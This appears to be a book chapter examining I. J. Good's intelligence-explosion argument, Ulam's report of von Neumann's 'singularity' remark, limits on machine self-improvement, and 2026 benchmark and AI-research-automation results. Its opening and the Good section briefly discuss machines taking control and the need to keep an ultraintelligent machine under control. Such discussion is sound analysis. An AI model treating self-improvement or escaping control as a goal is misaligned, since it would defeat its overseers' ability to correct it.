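Turing's reasons support his conclusion that machines would surpass human thinkers better than his conclusion that they would take control. A machine that never dies and can exchange everything it knows with others should accumulate more knowledge than any one person can. But chess programs have been far stronger than any human player for years without gaining control of anything. To take control, a machine would also need some means of acting in the world, and either a purpose of its own or people who gave it one.

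### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Turing on German naval codes during the war, combined the two ideas. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, considered a machine that designs other machines, and his argument has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
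2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would be left far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Several outlets, including Gizmodo, quote the conclusion without the condition. The condition mattered to Good because a machine nobody could control might not use its inventions for anyone's benefit.

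The third step is stronger than it looks. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine and it is a much better designer than they are, it should be able to improve its own design. Good also assumed more than the argument requires. To start the process, a machine would only have to excel at designing machines, and surpassing people at everything else would not be enough.

I. J. Good thought that people would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both before they could build such a machine. This now looks doubtful, because engineers have since made very capable systems by training networks they only partly understand. However, nobody has yet built a machine that meets his definition.

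The fourth step is the weak one, because each machine may be better than the last while the improvements become smaller or slower. Yudkowsky recast Good's argument as a question about how much extra intelligence a system gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. If the first new generation takes a year to design and each generation is 10 per cent better than the last, how quickly machines become ten times better, by whatever measure we choose, depends on how the design time changes.

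| Time needed for each new generation | Years until machines are ten times better |
|---|---|
| Always one year | 25 |
| 9 per cent less than the one before | about 10 |
| 20 per cent more than the one before | about 472 |

In the second case, all later generations, however many, would fit into roughly one more year. Physical limits would stop any real process before that. In the third case, machines would keep improving, but nobody alive at the start would see a tenfold change. Good's premises are compatible with all three cases, so they don't establish that an explosion would happen.

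### Ulam's report

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops giving a finite value, such as the date on which a curve would reach infinity. Many writers credit von Neumann with first applying the word to technology, based on a tribute that Ulam published in 1958, the year after von Neumann's death.

Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in human life. He said this progress gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. His account is a one-sentence summary, so we can't tell whether "singularity" was von Neumann's word or Ulam's. Ulam gave no date for it and didn't mention computers or intelligence in this account. Von Neumann also worried about nuclear weapons and deliberate changes to the climate,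 and he could have had either in mind.

The sentence is therefore poor evidence that von Neumann expected machines to surpass people. If anything, his Illinois lectures suggest he doubted it. He thought it quite possible that engineers were already close to the limits of complication they could reach without a fundamentally new theory of information, though he immediately added that such statements can sound "awfully ridiculous 5 years later".

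History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the idea in its present form to Good's 1965 paper. That is more accurate than tracing it to Ulam's sentence, because Good made an argument about machine intelligence and Ulam's sentence doesn't contain one.

### Why human ability need not be a ceiling

The human brain evolved in creatures that had to find food, avoid predators and get along with one another. Modern science is only about four centuries old, too short a time for the brain to have adapted to it. It would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had still produced the highest possible level of scientific ability.

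A brain also has physical constraints that a computer doesn't. It has to fit through the birth canal and run on the energy a body can supply, while engineers can give a computer more chips and more power. Turing noted that machine parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. A machine that thought as well as a scientist but a thousand times faster would do a year's thinking in less than nine hours. The extra speed would let it try many more ideas, though not necessarily better ones.

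The ability to copy machines may matter even more. It takes well over ten years to train a surgeon, and the next student has to start from the beginning. Engineers can copy the weights of a trained network in minutes, run thousands of copies at once, and apply an improvement in one to all the others. But the copies also have the same faults, so a thousand of them may give the same wrong answer, which was also a weakness of von Neumann's voting machines.

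Games show that a program can surpass the people who wrote it. In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM reported that his checkers program had learned to play better than he did. In 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which learned go by playing against itself, without studying human games. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Nobody at DeepMind could play go nearly as well as either program. However, the rules of go are fixed and a program can determine the winner by computation alone, so success at go doesn't guarantee success in laboratory research.

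### What could slow machines down

Some tasks leave no room for improvement. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine could do better. Other tasks can always be done better, but each improvement takes more work than the last. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Progress had stayed fast because the industry kept adding researchers.

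Training networks has a similar pattern. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting text is roughly proportional to the computing used to train it raised to the power −0.05. Ten times as much computing reduces the error by about 11 per cent. A small reduction in error can make the difference between failing a task and completing it, so the model's abilities may improve by more than 11 per cent. But without better methods, each further reduction would take much more computing than the last.

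The need for experiments may impose a firmer limit. Suppose a project takes six months of thinking and four months of waiting for cells to grow. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would cut the project from ten months to four, making it only two and a half times as fast. The machine might save more time by choosing more informative experiments or running several at once. It could also simulate some experiments, if people already understood the system well enough to trust the simulation. Mathematics has no such delays, which is one reason to expect machines to overtake people there first.

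Von Neumann pointed out another difficulty in comparing machines and people. He said it is meaningless to call an automaton good or bad, fast or slow, without specifying the environment in which it works. People do well on the surface of the earth and badly at the bottom of the ocean. A test score likewise shows how a system performs under the conditions of that test, and the same system can score very differently under other conditions.

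### What the tests measured in 2026

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems published by Epoch AI, an American research organisation. Mathematicians wrote the problems in its hardest group, Tier 4, to be on the scale of a short research project. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. Epoch found errors in many FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on this set in September. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

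No single mathematician could be expected to do as well across all these fields, so the machine exceeds individual experts on this kind of problem. This comparison calls for caution because the problems have definite answers that a program can check, and the machine didn't choose them. OpenAI also paid for much of FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, although Epoch keeps some back. Leaked answers can't explain the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, however.

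ARC-AGI-3, a test by the ARC Prize Foundation, measures something closer to everyday learning. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and goals of small computer games by trial and error. People can solve all the games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, no leading model scored more than about 0.5 per cent. In September it published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

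The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. It passes game events to the model, sends the model's moves back to the game, and determines how much of the earlier play the model can still use.

| Harness | What it provides | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The same software for models from every company | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | Also uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view | 99.9% |

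The foundation uses the lower score to compare models. The higher score shows what the model can do with this software, which helps it much as a notebook might help a person. That is still informative, because people who use the model in practice can also give it better software. Both scores date from the same day, so the difference between them doesn't show progress over time. Even a perfect score couldn't show that a machine surpasses people at these games, because people already solve them all. The foundation says it doesn't claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

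METR, a research organisation in California, measures how long a task a model can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and have the model attempt the same ones. They then fit a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR gave GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of 214 minutes, compared with about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. Estimates of the horizon's doubling time range from about three months to a little over four, and METR's correction in March reduced some recent values by up to a fifth.

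A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, so it would usually be too unreliable to replace an employee for two working days. METR's tasks also tend to have clear goals and results that a program can score, while much office work has neither. The rapid growth in horizons is good evidence that models can handle longer tasks than before, but weak evidence that they exceed people at long tasks in general. The trials of household robots show that models remain well behind people at physical tasks.

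### AI systems that do AI research

Good's argument depends above all on a machine's ability to design better machines. The companies that build AI systems now measure how much of this work their own systems do. Anthropic has published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said this share had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to rate it, so the figure is hard for outsiders to check.

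Despite this striking increase in six months, Anthropic has not found a sustained twofold speed-up in its progress. The two findings are compatible because the index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes, and Good's argument depends on speed. Suppose that the work Claude leads once took up 26 per cent of the researchers' time and now takes none. The other 74 per cent would remain, so research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, Claude would have to halve the total time, including the time researchers now spend waiting for experiments to finish.

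OpenAI gave a similar account in *Research acceleration* (2026), saying that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI's agents had needed human help on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

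These are companies' reports about their own products. Kirgis and colleagues made a more independent check in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, which would have been surprising until recently, but the papers' original authors judged the agents' research and rejected both pieces of work. Another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result on one of the questions.

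Two cases can't establish how often such agents fail, and both companies have since released stronger models. Researchers may also judge too harshly when someone else answers their own question. Still, the result fits the test scores. Models do best when a program can check the answer, and the agents in this study had trouble with research that experts had to judge.

Designing AI systems involves both kinds of work. A program can check whether a new training method reduces a model's error, so a machine could try thousands of small variations and keep the best, as AlphaGo Zero kept what won games. But each serious trial uses expensive chips for days or weeks, and someone has to decide which ideas to test. If machines become better than people at making that choice, Good's third step will have strong support. How fast they improve after that will still depend on how much each new idea helps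 and how long it takes to test.
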